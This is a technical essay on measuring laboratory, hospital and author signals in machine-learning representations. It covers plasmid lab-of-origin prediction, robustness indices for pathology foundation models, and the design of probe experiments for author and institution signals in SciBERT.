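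This works only where depositors acknowledged their sources. Camargo, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids*, found that sequences from one laboratory were often very similar and regarded this as a form of leakage. They grouped each laboratory's sequences by edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one sequence into another, and placed each group entirely in either the training set or the validation set. However, they kept the original test set, so their final top-ten accuracy of 90% may be partly due to similarities between test and training sequences.

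### Design habits, shared parts and research subjects

Crook and colleagues attribute a laboratory's signature to the many choices that go into designing a plasmid. Some of these choices resemble writing style. For example, several three-letter DNA sequences can encode the same amino acid, so two laboratories can encode the same protein with different DNA. But a laboratory may also be recognisable by the parts it reuses from one plasmid to the next, such as the backbone it inserts genes into. The inserted genes depend mainly on what the laboratory studies.

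The success of BLAST suggests that copied DNA largely explains why plasmids can be traced to laboratories. Matching stretches of DNA identified the laboratory about two thirds of the time, even with known lineages kept apart. Those stretches could be backbones or genes, so this result doesn't separate the effect of shared parts from that of research subject. The team in third place used no neural network and relied on short DNA sequences, yet it ranked the right laboratory in the top ten for at least 93% of the plasmids. Short DNA sequences have the same weakness as character sequences in stylometry, which reflect the subject as well as the writer.

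The competitors also received some topic information directly. Each plasmid came with notes on its host species, such as yeast, fly, mouse or human, and on its resistance genes, growth temperature and other properties. A laboratory that works only on flies is easier to identify once the species is known. A classifier given only these notes would be a topic-only baseline, similar to giving a language model a few keywords and asking who works on that topic. Neither Crook and colleagues nor Camargo and colleagues report such a baseline.

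Camargo and colleagues examined which parts of a sequence their model used. They divided the DNA into tokens, short strings of letters that often occur together, and estimated each token's influence with integrated gradients. This method adds up how the model's output changes as the input moves gradually from a neutral starting point to the real sequence. They then averaged the results for each laboratory and subtracted the average for all laboratories. David Root's laboratory had a particularly distinctive set of tokens, which they suggest may reflect unique design choices. But a laboratory would also have distinctive tokens if it deposited many plasmids with one unusual backbone or studied an unusual family of genes. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to map the tokens back to their positions in the plasmid.

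The model's performance on new laboratories also suggests that it depends on closely related plasmids. Camargo and colleagues removed 50 laboratories at a time from the training data, then tried to match each laboratory's plasmids to a single example from that laboratory. Half the time the right laboratory ranked seventh or better out of more than 1,300, but in the worst tenth of cases it ranked 685th or lower. One would expect this spread if some plasmids were near copies of the chosen example and others had little in common with it. The researchers don't mention keeping lineages apart in this experiment, so some of the matches may have been between versions of one plasmid. The spread could also arise because some laboratories have more consistent habits than others.

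In *Ranking labs-of-origin for genetically engineered DNA using Metric Learning* (2021), an earlier paper on the same model, Camargo, Soares and Marques noticed many similar sequences from different laboratories in the middle of a two-dimensional map. They suspected that these came from small laboratories with similar design techniques, but warned that reducing 200 dimensions to two could also have produced the cluster. The sequences may also be similar because small laboratories use the same widely available backbones.

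Shared parts and research subjects seem likely to explain more of the signature than design habits do, but nobody appears to have measured how much each contributes. This should be easier with plasmids than with papers, because a plasmid's components can be separated. Researchers could delete the inserted genes from every sequence and see how far accuracy falls. They could then also delete every long stretch that occurs in another plasmid from the same laboratory, so that a classifier would have to rely on subtler habits. Comparing plasmids from different laboratories that carry the same gene for use in the same host species would be like comparing papers on the same topic.

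Little seems to have been published on recognising laboratories from plasmids since 2025. The nearest recent work, *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (2026), describes a watermark for two AI models that write DNA, in which a secret key slightly influences the choice of each token. A detector with the key found all 3,088 marked sequences from each model, and still found them after a change to a single letter. Unlike a laboratory's signature, this mark is added deliberately and doesn't depend on what the DNA is for. Researchers could add such a mark to some of the sequences in an attribution test to check whether their controls for topic preserve a genuine signal of origin.

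## Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathologists diagnose cancer by staining thin slices of tissue and examining them under a microscope. Many laboratories now also scan the slices, and companies and universities have trained large image models, called pathology foundation models, on millions of small patches from these scans. A model turns each patch into a representation, which a small classifier can use to detect tumours or distinguish cancer types. Another small classifier can usually identify which hospital the patch came from using the same representation.

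A laboratory's papers and plasmids are recognisable partly by their research subject. In pathology images, however, much of a hospital's signature has physical causes separate from the disease, so researchers can change the signature without changing the tissue.

### Cutting, staining and scanning

Every laboratory cuts, stains and scans tissue a little differently. According to BIFOLD, a machine learning institute in Berlin, these differences are medically irrelevant but visible to AI models. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) also lists tissue processing before staining as a source of variation.

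Researchers can isolate some of these causes. *SCORPION* (2025) scanned each of 480 tissue samples on five scanners and aligned the images. If a model represents two aligned patches differently, the scanner must be responsible. Another public dataset, PLISM, covers 46 types of human tissue and every combination of 13 staining procedures and seven scanners. The different stains are on neighbouring slices, which have the same structure but not exactly the same cells. There is no equivalent for papers, because laboratories choose their own topics, whereas researchers can scan the same tissue on any scanner.

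The way a scanner shifts a patch's representation depends on the slide as well as the scanner. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, used other regions of the same slide to predict how a change of scanner would move a patch's representation. This brought representations from different scanners 16% to 39% closer together on average. Using regions from unrelated slides on the same scanner worked less well.

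In ordinary hospital archives, the causes are harder to separate because hospitals treat different patients. Site labels can make this worse. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public archive, each site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer. A probe for these codes could therefore score well by detecting the cancer type.

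### Predicting the medical centre

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, avoided this by choosing five TCGA centres and five cancer types that overlapped. Of the 25 possible combinations, 20 had data. They took ten slides from each and ten patches from each slide, 2,000 patches in all.

Logistic regression on the representations of ten foundation models identified the centre of roughly 93% to 99% of patches. It identified the cancer type less often, for example 83% of the time with Phikon-v2, the model that revealed the centre most clearly. Cancer type can't explain how accurately the centre was identified, because guessing the centre from cancer type alone could be right only 25% of the time, no better than always naming one of the two centres that supplied all five types.

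Recognising individual slides might explain a little of a hospital probe's accuracy. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) used nine prostate slides, each from a different patient at the same hospital. Using seven models, they identified which slide a patch came from 81% to 90% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. A hospital probe could therefore succeed by recognising a slide it had seen in training. De Jong and colleagues don't say whether they split the data by slide to prevent this.

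De Jong and colleagues also traced mistakes about cancer type to the medical centre. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a patch the most common label among the training patches with the most similar representations. Whenever it chose the wrong cancer, they counted how many of the neighbours with that label came from the same centre as the patch. They limited this to breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied images, so one in five should match by chance. The share was higher than that for every model. With Phikon-v2, the closest of these neighbours came from the patch's own centre more than 95% of the time.

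So the institution signal was strong enough to interfere with recognising the biology. De Jong and colleagues suspected that it also affects logistic regression, even though that method can give less weight to irrelevant directions. Their evidence was that logistic regression tended to fail on the same patches where the nearest-neighbour classifier made centre-related errors. This evidence is less convincing, because some patches may be hard for both classifiers.

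### Counting neighbours

To compare models, de Jong and colleagues proposed a robustness index. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar representations. They then added up the counts over all patches and divided:

R = (neighbours with the same biological class) / (neighbours from the same medical centre)

An index above 1 means that neighbours share a cancer type more often than they share a centre. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 0.74.

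In De Jong and colleagues' data, a representation that ignored the centre and was organised entirely by biology would score about 4 on the index, because about a quarter of neighbours would still share the centre by chance. De Jong and colleagues wrote that the index would approach infinity for such a representation.

A second problem is that neighbours with the same class and the same centre count on both sides of the division. PathoROB, a later benchmark, therefore uses a different formula under the same name:

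RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same class from another centre, and OS is the number with another class from the same centre. The formula ignores neighbours that share both properties or neither, because they don't show which property brought the patches together. The table compares the two versions for a patch with ten neighbours:

| Same class, same centre | Same class, other centre (SO) | Other class, same centre (OS) | Other class, other centre | First index | PathoROB index |
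|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | undefined |

In the third row, every neighbour comes from the patch's own centre, but the first index is still 0.80 because most neighbours also share the patch's class. PathoROB's index is 0. A score of 0.80 therefore means that the centre dominates on the first index, but that biology dominates on PathoROB's, where the dividing line is 0.5.

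### Twenty models on PathoROB

De Jong's group and the Berlin researchers built PathoROB and published their article on it in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. The benchmark contains about 100,000 patches in 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. Ebbert and Della Corte report that 20 foundation models scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69).

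The biological signal therefore outweighed the hospital signal in most of these models, but probes could still identify the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy, according to BIFOLD. BIFOLD also describes a classifier that labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital it associated with healthy tissue.

The index measures whether biology or the centre has more influence on which patches are close together, so it can't replace a probe, which tests whether the centre can be recovered at all. Virchow2 had the best score in the first study, but logistic regression identified the centre for 95.7% of patches from its shorter, 1,280-number representation.

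### Stain normalisation and batch correction

Stain normalisation changes an image's colours to match those of a reference image before the model processes it. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* that hospital signatures remained after normalisation. This isn't surprising if scanners also differ in sharpness or image processing, which changing the colours doesn't correct. The signatures also appeared in several of the main directions of variation in the representations, so deleting one direction wouldn't have removed them either.

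Batch correction adjusts the representations rather than the images, so that those from different hospitals have similar distributions. Like linear erasure of a topic, it can also remove real signal, for example when one hospital treats mostly advanced cancers. For this reason, De Jong and colleagues doubted that anyone could remove the centre signal afterwards without bias. *Sources of Batch Effects in Histopathology* likewise describes complete removal as rarely feasible in studies with varied sites and populations.

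PathoROB's developers combined both methods. BIFOLD says such corrections substantially reduced the risk of hospital-driven errors, but Ebbert and Della Corte note that performance still dropped across medical centres.

A diagnosis can still be fairly stable when representations shift. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, found that several foundation models performed well under controlled changes of stain and scanner, especially when the training data for the diagnosis included a few slides with varied stains. A few examples that break the usual pattern also helped authorship classifiers when topics changed.

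### Fine-tuning for robustness

Correcting the model itself has worked better. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten existing models to make them less sensitive to differences in stains and scanners. Their average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. All ten models improved, and most also did better on other pathology tasks.

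The change was largest on Camelyon, the part of PathoROB with lymph node images from five Dutch hospitals, where Phikon-v2's index rose from 0.02 to 0.70. Before fine-tuning, the model's representations fell into groups that matched the hospitals but not the presence of a tumour. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the groups scored 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for tumour. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.01 for hospital and 0.67 for tumour.

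In the original groups, images from the three hospitals that used the same type of scanner formed a single cloud. The other two hospitals each used a different scanner, and their images formed two separate clouds. Much of what looked like a hospital signature in this model was therefore probably a scanner signature.

Filiot and colleagues work for a company, Waiv, and as of September 2026 their preprint didn't explain how they had fine-tuned the models. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* presents SPECTRA, which is intended as a public alternative and uses the PLISM images. In each training step, the model is given a patch with one combination of stain and scanner and must find the same spot in the tissue among 900 patches that all share another combination, so it can't find the match by recognising the stain or scanner. Drawing Reddit comments from the same conversation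 served a similar purpose in authorship training.

SPECTRA raised the PathoROB index of all seven models tested, by between 0.05 and 0.37. The accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier for the biological classes changed by at most half a point on average, so the models hadn't lost much biological information. The gains in the index are slightly overstated, because the researchers also used PathoROB to decide which version of each model to keep. But the models became better at matching tissue across stains and scanners not used in training. With different stains, they found the right patch among 256 candidates 88% to 93% of the time, compared with 56% to 83% before.

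Despite these gains, a probe could still identify the hospital from the representations, because a model can move patches of the same tissue closer together while only shrinking the difference between hospitals.

### Images behind the average

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, showed that the PathoROB index can depend on a small part of the data. An image doesn't contribute if all its neighbours share both class and centre with it, or if they share neither. On Camelyon, only 10% to 46% of images contributed, depending on the model, so two models' scores could be based on different images.

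Their alternative gives every image a score. For each one, they find the five nearest images with the same class from another centre and call the average distance d(SO). They do the same for the five nearest images with another class from the same centre and call this average d(OS). The margin is

(d(OS) − d(SO)) / (d(OS) + d(SO)).

If the two distances are 0.3 and 0.2, the margin is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The margin is positive when images of the same tissue type from other hospitals are closer, and negative when images of other tissue from the same hospital are closer.

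The table shows five of the 20 models on Camelyon. The second column comes from a nearest-neighbour classifier.

| Model | Centre identified | PathoROB index | Images that count in the index | Median margin | Images with a margin of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 95.7% | 0.81 | 31.4% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 95.4% | 0.66 | 35.9% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 0.52 | 13.0% | 0.04 | 37.0% |
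| UNI | 99.9% | 0.11 | 9.6% | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 99.9% | 0.02 | 16.9% | −0.21 | 93.2% |

Virchow2 and CONCH have the same median, but CONCH has many more images for which the hospital outweighs the biology. All 20 models had some such images, and the average margin among the worst tenth of images was negative for every model. All the models distinguished tumour from normal tissue with at least 92.6% accuracy, so they differ mainly in how much the hospital affects them.

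Grisi and colleagues also checked whether the margin predicts mistakes. They trained linear classifiers to detect a biological class on data in which it was increasingly correlated with the hospital. Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on three datasets. The correlations for the PathoROB index were nearly as high, at 0.86 to 0.92. The older index is therefore adequate for ranking models, and the margin is mainly useful for finding the images on which a model is vulnerable.

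### Same topic or same laboratory

The neighbour comparison could be applied to papers, with topic in place of biological class and laboratory in place of hospital. SO would then count neighbouring papers on the same topic from another laboratory, and OS would count neighbouring papers on another topic from the same laboratory. The 148 triplets in the authorship study allow nearly the same comparison, because the right answer comes from another field and the wrong answer from the anchor's own field.

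Suppose Ito and Weber each lead a laboratory, and the style cue is a habit of phrasing in the laboratory's papers. The table gives the PathoROB index for up to 25 neighbours per paper, and the accuracy of a probe on same-topic pairs:

| The representation contains | Index | Accuracy on same-topic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| neither topic nor style cue | 0.50 | 50% |
| topic only | 1.00 | 50% |
| style cue only | 0.32 | 80% |
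| topic and style cue | 1.00 | 80% |

In the last row, the nearest papers share both topic and phrasing, so none of them is on another topic and the index is 1. The representation still contains an institution signal. Among neighbours on the same topic, 85% come from the paper's own laboratory, compared with 82% when the representation contains only topic. The index does not capture this difference because it ignores neighbours that share both properties.

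A low index is better evidence, provided that the two kinds of paper are equally common. Otherwise the index also depends on how many papers of each kind there are. If other laboratories have published 500 papers on a topic and the laboratory has 20 papers on other topics, a representation with no information would have an index of about 0.96 (500/520). The margin has a similar problem, since the closest five of 500 papers will usually be closer than the closest five of 20. PathoROB avoids this by balancing its datasets, and a researcher could do the same by sampling equal numbers of each kind of paper.

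The topic labels are a more serious difficulty because a paper's topic, unlike the presence of a tumour in a patch, depends on how finely someone divides the subject. Broad labels can again make a laboratory's speciality look like an institution signal, and narrow labels can lower the index by splitting one laboratory's project into several topics.

Even with good labels, a low index would show only that something shared within the laboratory outweighs the labelled topic. This could be phrasing, a favourite method, a dataset or a document template. In pathology, scanning the same tissue on two scanners isolates the scanner's effect. The closest equivalent for papers may be a simultaneous discovery, in which two laboratories independently reach and write up the same result.

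## Designing a test for author and institution signals in a scientific model

Suppose a researcher wants to test SciBERT for an author signal with a linear probe. Ideally, they would compare versions of the same paper written by different authors. Such versions aren't available, so they have to find papers by different authors that are otherwise as similar as possible.

The right controls depend on which signal the test is meant to measure, so the researcher should choose the signal before seeing any scores. Topic, method, dataset and framing are all confounds in a test of writing style. A test of scientific taste should hold only the topic fixed, because framing and the choice of method are part of the signal.

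To test for an institution signal, the researcher also has to choose whether to label authors by laboratory, department or university, and many scientists belong to several institutions. *The Wandering Scholars* (Lerner, Manley and colleagues, 2025), a study of academics who changed universities, describes a paper on which Sangeeta Bhatia listed MIT, the Broad Institute, a hospital and a medical foundation, with an email address at MIT. Lerner and colleagues used the email domain as the label because their data gave at most one email address per author.

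### Names and co-authors

Author labels usually come from a database that uses an algorithm to group papers by person. The algorithm can split one person's papers across several profiles or combine several people's papers in one. *OpenAlex* (2025), a study of that catalogue, reports that the Nobel laureate Claudia Goldin's papers are spread across three profiles. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) describes an OpenAlex profile for Xiaohong Chen with 19,030 publications, which probably combines several people's work.

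In *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, Porter (2026) compared the papers that two databases, OpenAlex and Dimensions, credited to researchers at 30 universities with the universities' own records. The records listed 50.4% of the OpenAlex papers and 69.6% of the Dimensions papers under the same researchers' names. An unmatched paper isn't necessarily a database error, since a university's records may be incomplete. Porter works for Digital Science, which owns Dimensions.

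Splitting one person into two profiles affects a probe differently from lumping several people into one. If both profiles of a split author are candidates, the probe can recognise the author and still be marked wrong for choosing the other profile. A lumped profile has no single style for the probe to learn, so a real author signal looks weaker. Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni (2026), in *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation*, point out that the usual accuracy scores for disambiguation systems don't explicitly separate the two errors.

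The labels can also make the topic confound worse, because OpenAlex uses an author's publication record to group papers. In an example from *Where Discovery Happens* (Chandra and Xu, 2025), OpenAlex would merge J. Smith and John Smith if both wrote about structural biology, but would keep a mathematician called John J. Smith separate. This is usually sensible, but a scientist who changes fields may end up with two profiles. Authors in the database would then seem more specialised than they really are, and would be easier to identify by topic.

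ORCID, a register in which researchers maintain their own publication lists, can help identify which papers belong to the same author. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, merged OpenAlex profiles that shared an ORCID identifier. Because some identifiers were attached to the wrong profile, the study also checked prolific authors with the same name and found 164 possible cases of one author's work being split across profiles. A test with 40 authors is small enough to check every publication list against the author's CV.

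When a paper has several authors, it is unclear whose signal it contains. In *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, Yang, Pei and Wu (2025) looked for personal macros, the shorthand commands that authors define in the typesetting system LaTeX. They credited an author with later uses of a macro if that author had used it in an earlier paper. First authors' macros appeared relatively more often in methods and results, and last authors' in introductions and discussions. Of the people the method identified as writers of a paper, 88% were also listed as writers in its published contribution statement, but the method missed 31% of the writers listed in those statements.

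A researcher could therefore test first authors on methods and results, and last authors on introductions and discussions. A matched pair of papers shouldn't share any authors. Single-author papers would make a cleaner test, but Yang and colleagues put the share of such papers in computer science at just 7% by the 2010s.

### Removing direct clues

The researcher should remove names, affiliations, email addresses, acknowledgements and grant numbers from every paper. They should also remove less obvious clues, such as links to a laboratory's code, the name of the ethics board that approved a study, and phrases like "our earlier work". If the text comes from LaTeX files, they should remove personal macros too.

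Deleting only self-citations leaves gaps that show where the authors cited themselves. In a test of style, it is simpler to delete all citations. But the choice of whom to cite may be part of the signal in a test of taste, so the researcher could instead replace self-citations with citations of other papers on the same point.

### Matching papers

The main test uses topic-matched pairs of papers, like those for Ito and Weber. Both papers in a pair should have the same narrow topic, method and dataset, and similar publication dates.

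The topic labels should come from someone other than the paper's authors, so that they don't contain the authors' phrasing. In medicine, the US National Library of Medicine's index terms serve this purpose. For science as a whole, *Scientific mobility, prestige and skill alignment in academic institutions* (Ferreira, Costas and colleagues, 2023) used a classification with 4,163 categories, which is much finer than the 13 fields of HALvest-Contrastive.

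Journals differ in house style and in who publishes in them. Adibekyan, Demangeon and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Prestige*, associate three leading astronomy journals with the United States, the United Kingdom and continental Europe. If papers aren't matched by journal, a probe could tell an American laboratory from a European one by spelling or section headings.

Each added condition reduces the number of pairs. Ito and Weber have 200 papers between them, but each has only ten on the other's usual topic, so they can form at most 20 pairs without using a paper twice. If half of these pairs also share a method, and half of those also share a journal, five are left. The researcher will therefore need many pairs of authors, and should choose authors whose topics overlap more than Ito's and Weber's.

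### Matching too closely

Matching can also remove the signal being tested, which is called over-control. Suppose Ito presents 80% of his papers as corrections of earlier work and Weber presents 20% of hers that way, whatever the topic. A probe that detects only this habit gets 80% of same-topic pairs right. If the researcher also matches papers by whether they are presented as corrections, the probe's accuracy falls to 50%. This extra matching is appropriate in a test of phrasing, but it removes a real trait in a test of scientific taste.

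Matching papers by dataset can also remove evidence of an author's judgement, as when Ito uses a difficult dataset because he distrusts the standard one. If he uses it because his laboratory owns it, matching removes a confound. The papers may not show which reason he had.

It helps to report scores at several levels of matching, from broad topic alone to topic, method, dataset, year and journal together, with the number of pairs at each level. Accuracy may fall at some level because matching has removed a confound, removed an author's trait, or left authors who are harder to tell apart. To rule out the last reason, the researcher can calculate every score on the same pairs, those that remain after the strictest matching, while matching the training papers more closely at each level.

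### Splits and controls

As with the chemists' molecules, an author probe needs a split by project, and an institution probe needs a split by author. The researcher can identify projects by linking preprints to their published versions and linking papers that report on the same experiment or grant.

Training the probe on Ito's papers on topic 2 can make it rely less on topic, but the researcher also needs these papers for the matched pairs. Cross-validation, which rotates papers through the test set, allows both uses. In training, the researcher can count each of these papers nine times to give Ito's two topics equal weight.

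The probe's score then needs several comparisons on the same papers:

- A topic-only baseline receives a few keywords that someone else has chosen. They should be narrower than the labels used for matching, or its score on matched pairs will be 50% by construction.
- A surface baseline receives word counts, which shows how much of the signal is readable without the model.
- A probe on an untrained copy of SciBERT shows what the architecture preserves without any learning from papers.
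- A probe for two pretend authors checks the procedure for mistakes. The pretend authors should have the same 9-to-1 division of topics as Ito and Weber, but otherwise the researcher assigns papers to them at random, so the probe should score 50% on matched pairs.

### Counting authors

To test significance, the researcher can shuffle names within topic groups, as described for control tasks. If a probe can identify one of Ito's projects, it may label all ten papers from that project correctly, which is closer to one independent success than to ten. In an author test, all the papers from a project should therefore receive the same shuffled name.

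A permutation test for institution signals has to shuffle institution labels between authors, keeping each author's papers together. Shuffling individual papers would scatter each author's work over several institutions, so even a probe that recognised only individuals would do better with the real labels. Suppose three authors from one university and three from another have written 60 papers on a topic. There are only 20 ways to assign three of the six authors to one university, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, however many papers they write. Testing three such topics together, with different authors in each, gives 8,000 arrangements and lowers the minimum to 1/8,000.

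Confidence intervals should also be calculated with authors as the independent units. Lerner and colleagues did this by repeatedly drawing authors at random, with replacement, and recalculating their results for each draw. The interval then shows how much a result might change with different authors. Treating each paper as independent usually makes the interval too narrow.

### Planting an author marker

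If the probe scores 50% on matched pairs, there may be no author signal, or the test may be unable to detect one. A positive control helps to separate these explanations. The researcher plants an artificial author marker in the papers and checks whether the probe detects it.

The pretend authors are suitable for this because they don't differ in style. The researcher could change "show" to "demonstrate" throughout 60% of one pretend author's papers and 40% of the other's, with the same shares on every topic, and use only "show" in the rest. If the marker appears in shares p and q of the two authors' papers, a perfect detector gets

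1/2 + (p − q)/2

of the matched pairs right, which is 60% here. The researcher then runs the whole procedure again, from computing the representations to the final test. If the probe still scores 50%, it could also have missed a real habit of this strength, and a null result for the real authors wouldn't count as evidence against an author signal. Repeating this with stronger and weaker markers shows how strong a signal has to be for the test to detect it.

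If the probe fails to detect the change of wording, the cause could be the model or the probe. To find out which, the researcher can add a small fixed vector to the marked papers' representations instead of changing their text. If the probe finds this vector, SciBERT probably hasn't kept the wording in a form that a linear probe can use. If it misses the vector too, there may be too little data.

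A probe that detects a single word may still miss a style made up of many faint habits. The researcher could use the personal macros as a more natural marker, leaving them in for this check and removing them for the real test. But Yang and colleagues found that authors adopt their collaborators' macros, so a macro may identify a group as well as a person.

### Researchers who changed employer

Even a successful author probe may be recognising a laboratory's habits, since most scientists in the data will have only one employer. Economists have a similar problem when they ask whether some universities are more productive or only employ more productive people. They use mover designs, which follow the same person from one institution to another. Lerner and colleagues write the outcome for researcher i at university u in year t as

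y = αᵢ + γᵤ + τₜ + ε,

where α is the contribution of the person, γ that of the university, τ that of the year, and ε is everything else. If nobody moved, each person would always appear with the same university, and the data couldn't separate α from γ.

For a scientific model, the outcome can be how strongly an institution probe favours university B over university A. The researcher trains the probe on scientists who stayed at A or B and tests it on people who moved from A to B. If their later papers still look like A's, the prediction follows the person. If they look like B's, it follows the place. These invented figures show the share of papers that such a probe assigns to B:

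| Authors, none of them in the training data | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Moved from A to B | 30% | 50% |
| Stayed at A | 20% | 24% |
| Stayed at B | 72% | 74% |

For the stayers, "before" and "after" refer to the same calendar years as for the movers. The share rose by 20 points for the movers and by 4 points for people who stayed at A, so we attribute the other 16 points to the move. That is about a third of the 50-point gap between the two groups of stayers in the later years. Moves from B to A should produce a similar change in the opposite direction.

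Before they left, the movers already looked more like B than their colleagues did, 30% against 20%. This could easily happen with real data, because universities hire people who fit their interests. Ferreira and colleagues compared the research topics of each institution's newcomers with those of the people already there. The median cosine similarity was 0.84, and it almost disappeared when they assigned the newcomers to institutions at random. They compared whole groups, so an individual newcomer may fit much less well.

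A researcher's topic can also change when they move. Lerner and colleagues studied 14,195 biomedical researchers who had moved, and used the journal each paper appeared in to predict how often patents would cite it. This prediction can change only if a researcher does different work or chooses different journals. After a move, it shifted by 20% to 30% of the difference between the old and new universities, mostly within the first few years. An institution probe could detect this change in topic and appear to be detecting the institution itself.

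A mover design assumes that nothing else about the person changes at the time of the move in a way that depends on the destination. This assumption is more plausible for phrasing than for topic. In a survey of 311 movers by Lerner and colleagues, the most common reasons for moving were better salaries and better research resources. Hardly anyone changes jobs to change their writing style, but someone who moves for better equipment will probably use it, and the methods in their papers will change.

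The researcher should therefore compare movers' papers with stayers' papers on the same narrow topic, especially topics the movers had worked on before. Scientists would change topics to some extent even without moving. Earlier studies summarised in *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) generally agree that scientists change topics gradually, so the comparison should also use stayers who changed topic about as much as the movers.

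Researchers who move also change co-authors. *Dynamics of scientific collaboration networks due to academic migrations* (2021), a study of 84,141 researchers, found that only about 30% of old collaborations continued after a move, and that they made up about 20% of the new network. If a new student drafts the papers after a move, a probe's output may change with the institution because the writer has changed. But scientists who stay also change collaborators. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (Yan and Ni, 2026) found that the share of new collaborators rose by only about two percentage points after a move. Comparing movers' single-author papers, where there are enough of them, would avoid this problem.

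The databases also contain false moves. When Lerner and colleagues looked up 100 of their movers, they found information on 75, of whom seven hadn't moved. For the other 68, the recorded year was right nearly 40% of the time and a year late just over half the time. Papers published soon after a move may also describe work done at the old university. It is safest to leave out papers published within about two years of the recorded date.

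Lumped profiles can also produce false movers. If one profile combines a Chen at A with another Chen at B, the later papers will look like B's because their author has always worked there. Splitting one author's papers across profiles hides real movers, because their later papers appear under a new profile. A second affiliation can also look like a move. In *Unsupervised embedding of trajectories captures the latent structure of mobility*, Murray, Yoon and colleagues (2021) traced nearly three million scientists between institutions, but their data include simultaneous posts as well as moves. They found that scientists tend to move between places that share a region or a language. The probe should therefore have a third option, a university similar to B, to check whether movers come to resemble B itself or only its country.

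If predictions still track the author after a move, the signal may still have come from the old institution. Someone who spent 15 years at A may have learned its habits and kept them. Comparing long and short stays at A would help, since habits learned there should be stronger after a long stay. Another check is to train an author probe on earlier papers by movers and stayers, then test it on their later papers. If it identifies movers about as accurately as stayers after the same number of years, the author signal doesn't depend much on the current employer.

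Existing mover studies don't indicate what result to expect. Lerner and colleagues estimate that place accounts for 15% to 30% of the differences between universities in patent citations. Chandra and Xu attribute 50% to 60% of the differences in life-science output to the institution. Yan and Ni found little lasting change in output or citations after a move, once they allowed for each person's earlier trend. The studies differ in outcome, field and method, and none of them measured writing.

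### An invented example

Suppose the researcher has followed this design with 40 authors who have written equal numbers of papers. The authors form 20 couples with overlapping topics, and each couple provides 20 matched pairs of papers. All the figures are invented:

| Classifier | Choosing among 40 authors (chance 2.5%) | Matched pairs (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's representations | 62% | 63% |
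| Word counts | 58% | 61% |
| Topic alone | 49% | 50% |

The probe's 62% accuracy at identifying one person out of 40 is a much stronger result than its 63% accuracy on a two-way choice. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, so the 63% is only moderately better than chance.

The probe picks the correct author out of 40 with 62% accuracy, well above chance, so the representations contain information related to the author. Topic alone reaches 49%, so most of this accuracy could come from topic. The remaining 13 points don't measure the author signal, because topic and style often point to the same person. The probe beats word counts by 4 points, which suggests that the model makes some information easier to use, but that information could be about topic.

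On matched pairs, the topic-only baseline falls to 50% accuracy, which is chance. This baseline uses finer keywords than the matching did, so the result suggests that the matching worked, though a narrower difference in subject could remain. The probe scores 13 points above chance, which is the main evidence for an author signal. If the two authors in each pair work at different institutions, this could also be an institution signal. To find out, the researcher would need pairs from the same laboratory or authors who changed institutions.

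If all 400 pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the probe's 63% would run from 58% to 68%. But the probe will do better on some couples than on others. If its scores for the 20 couples have a standard deviation of 16 points, the interval widens to about 56% to 70%. That still excludes 50%, so there is still evidence of some signal.

Word counts also beat chance, by 11 points, so much of the signal is available from the words themselves. The probe's lead of 2 points is eight pairs out of 400. If the two classifiers disagreed on 80 pairs, the probe would have been right on 44 and word counts on 36, which could easily happen by chance. The example therefore supports the claim that the papers contain an author signal and the representations retain it, but not that the model has made the signal easier to detect.

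That last result is null, so it needs its own positive control. The researcher could plant a marker in the word order, for instance by putting "however" at the start of a sentence for one pretend author and in the middle for the other. Word counts can't detect this difference, so if the probe does, the test can at least find a stylistic difference that the model captures and word counts miss.

### From decoding to use

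None of these scores shows that the model uses the author signal. Word counts identify the author in 61% of the matched pairs, but a list of word counts performs no computation with that information. A model's vectors may likewise preserve traces of an author's phrasing simply because they preserve much of the text.

To test whether the model uses the signal, the researcher has to change the signal and observe the model's own output. SciBERT's output is a guess at a missing word. Suppose Ito tends to write "elucidate" where Weber writes "explain". The researcher gives SciBERT a sentence with this verb missing, preceded by a passage from either Ito or Weber. The two passages are on the same topic and contain neither verb. If "elucidate" is more likely after Ito's passage than after Weber's, something in the passages has affected the prediction.

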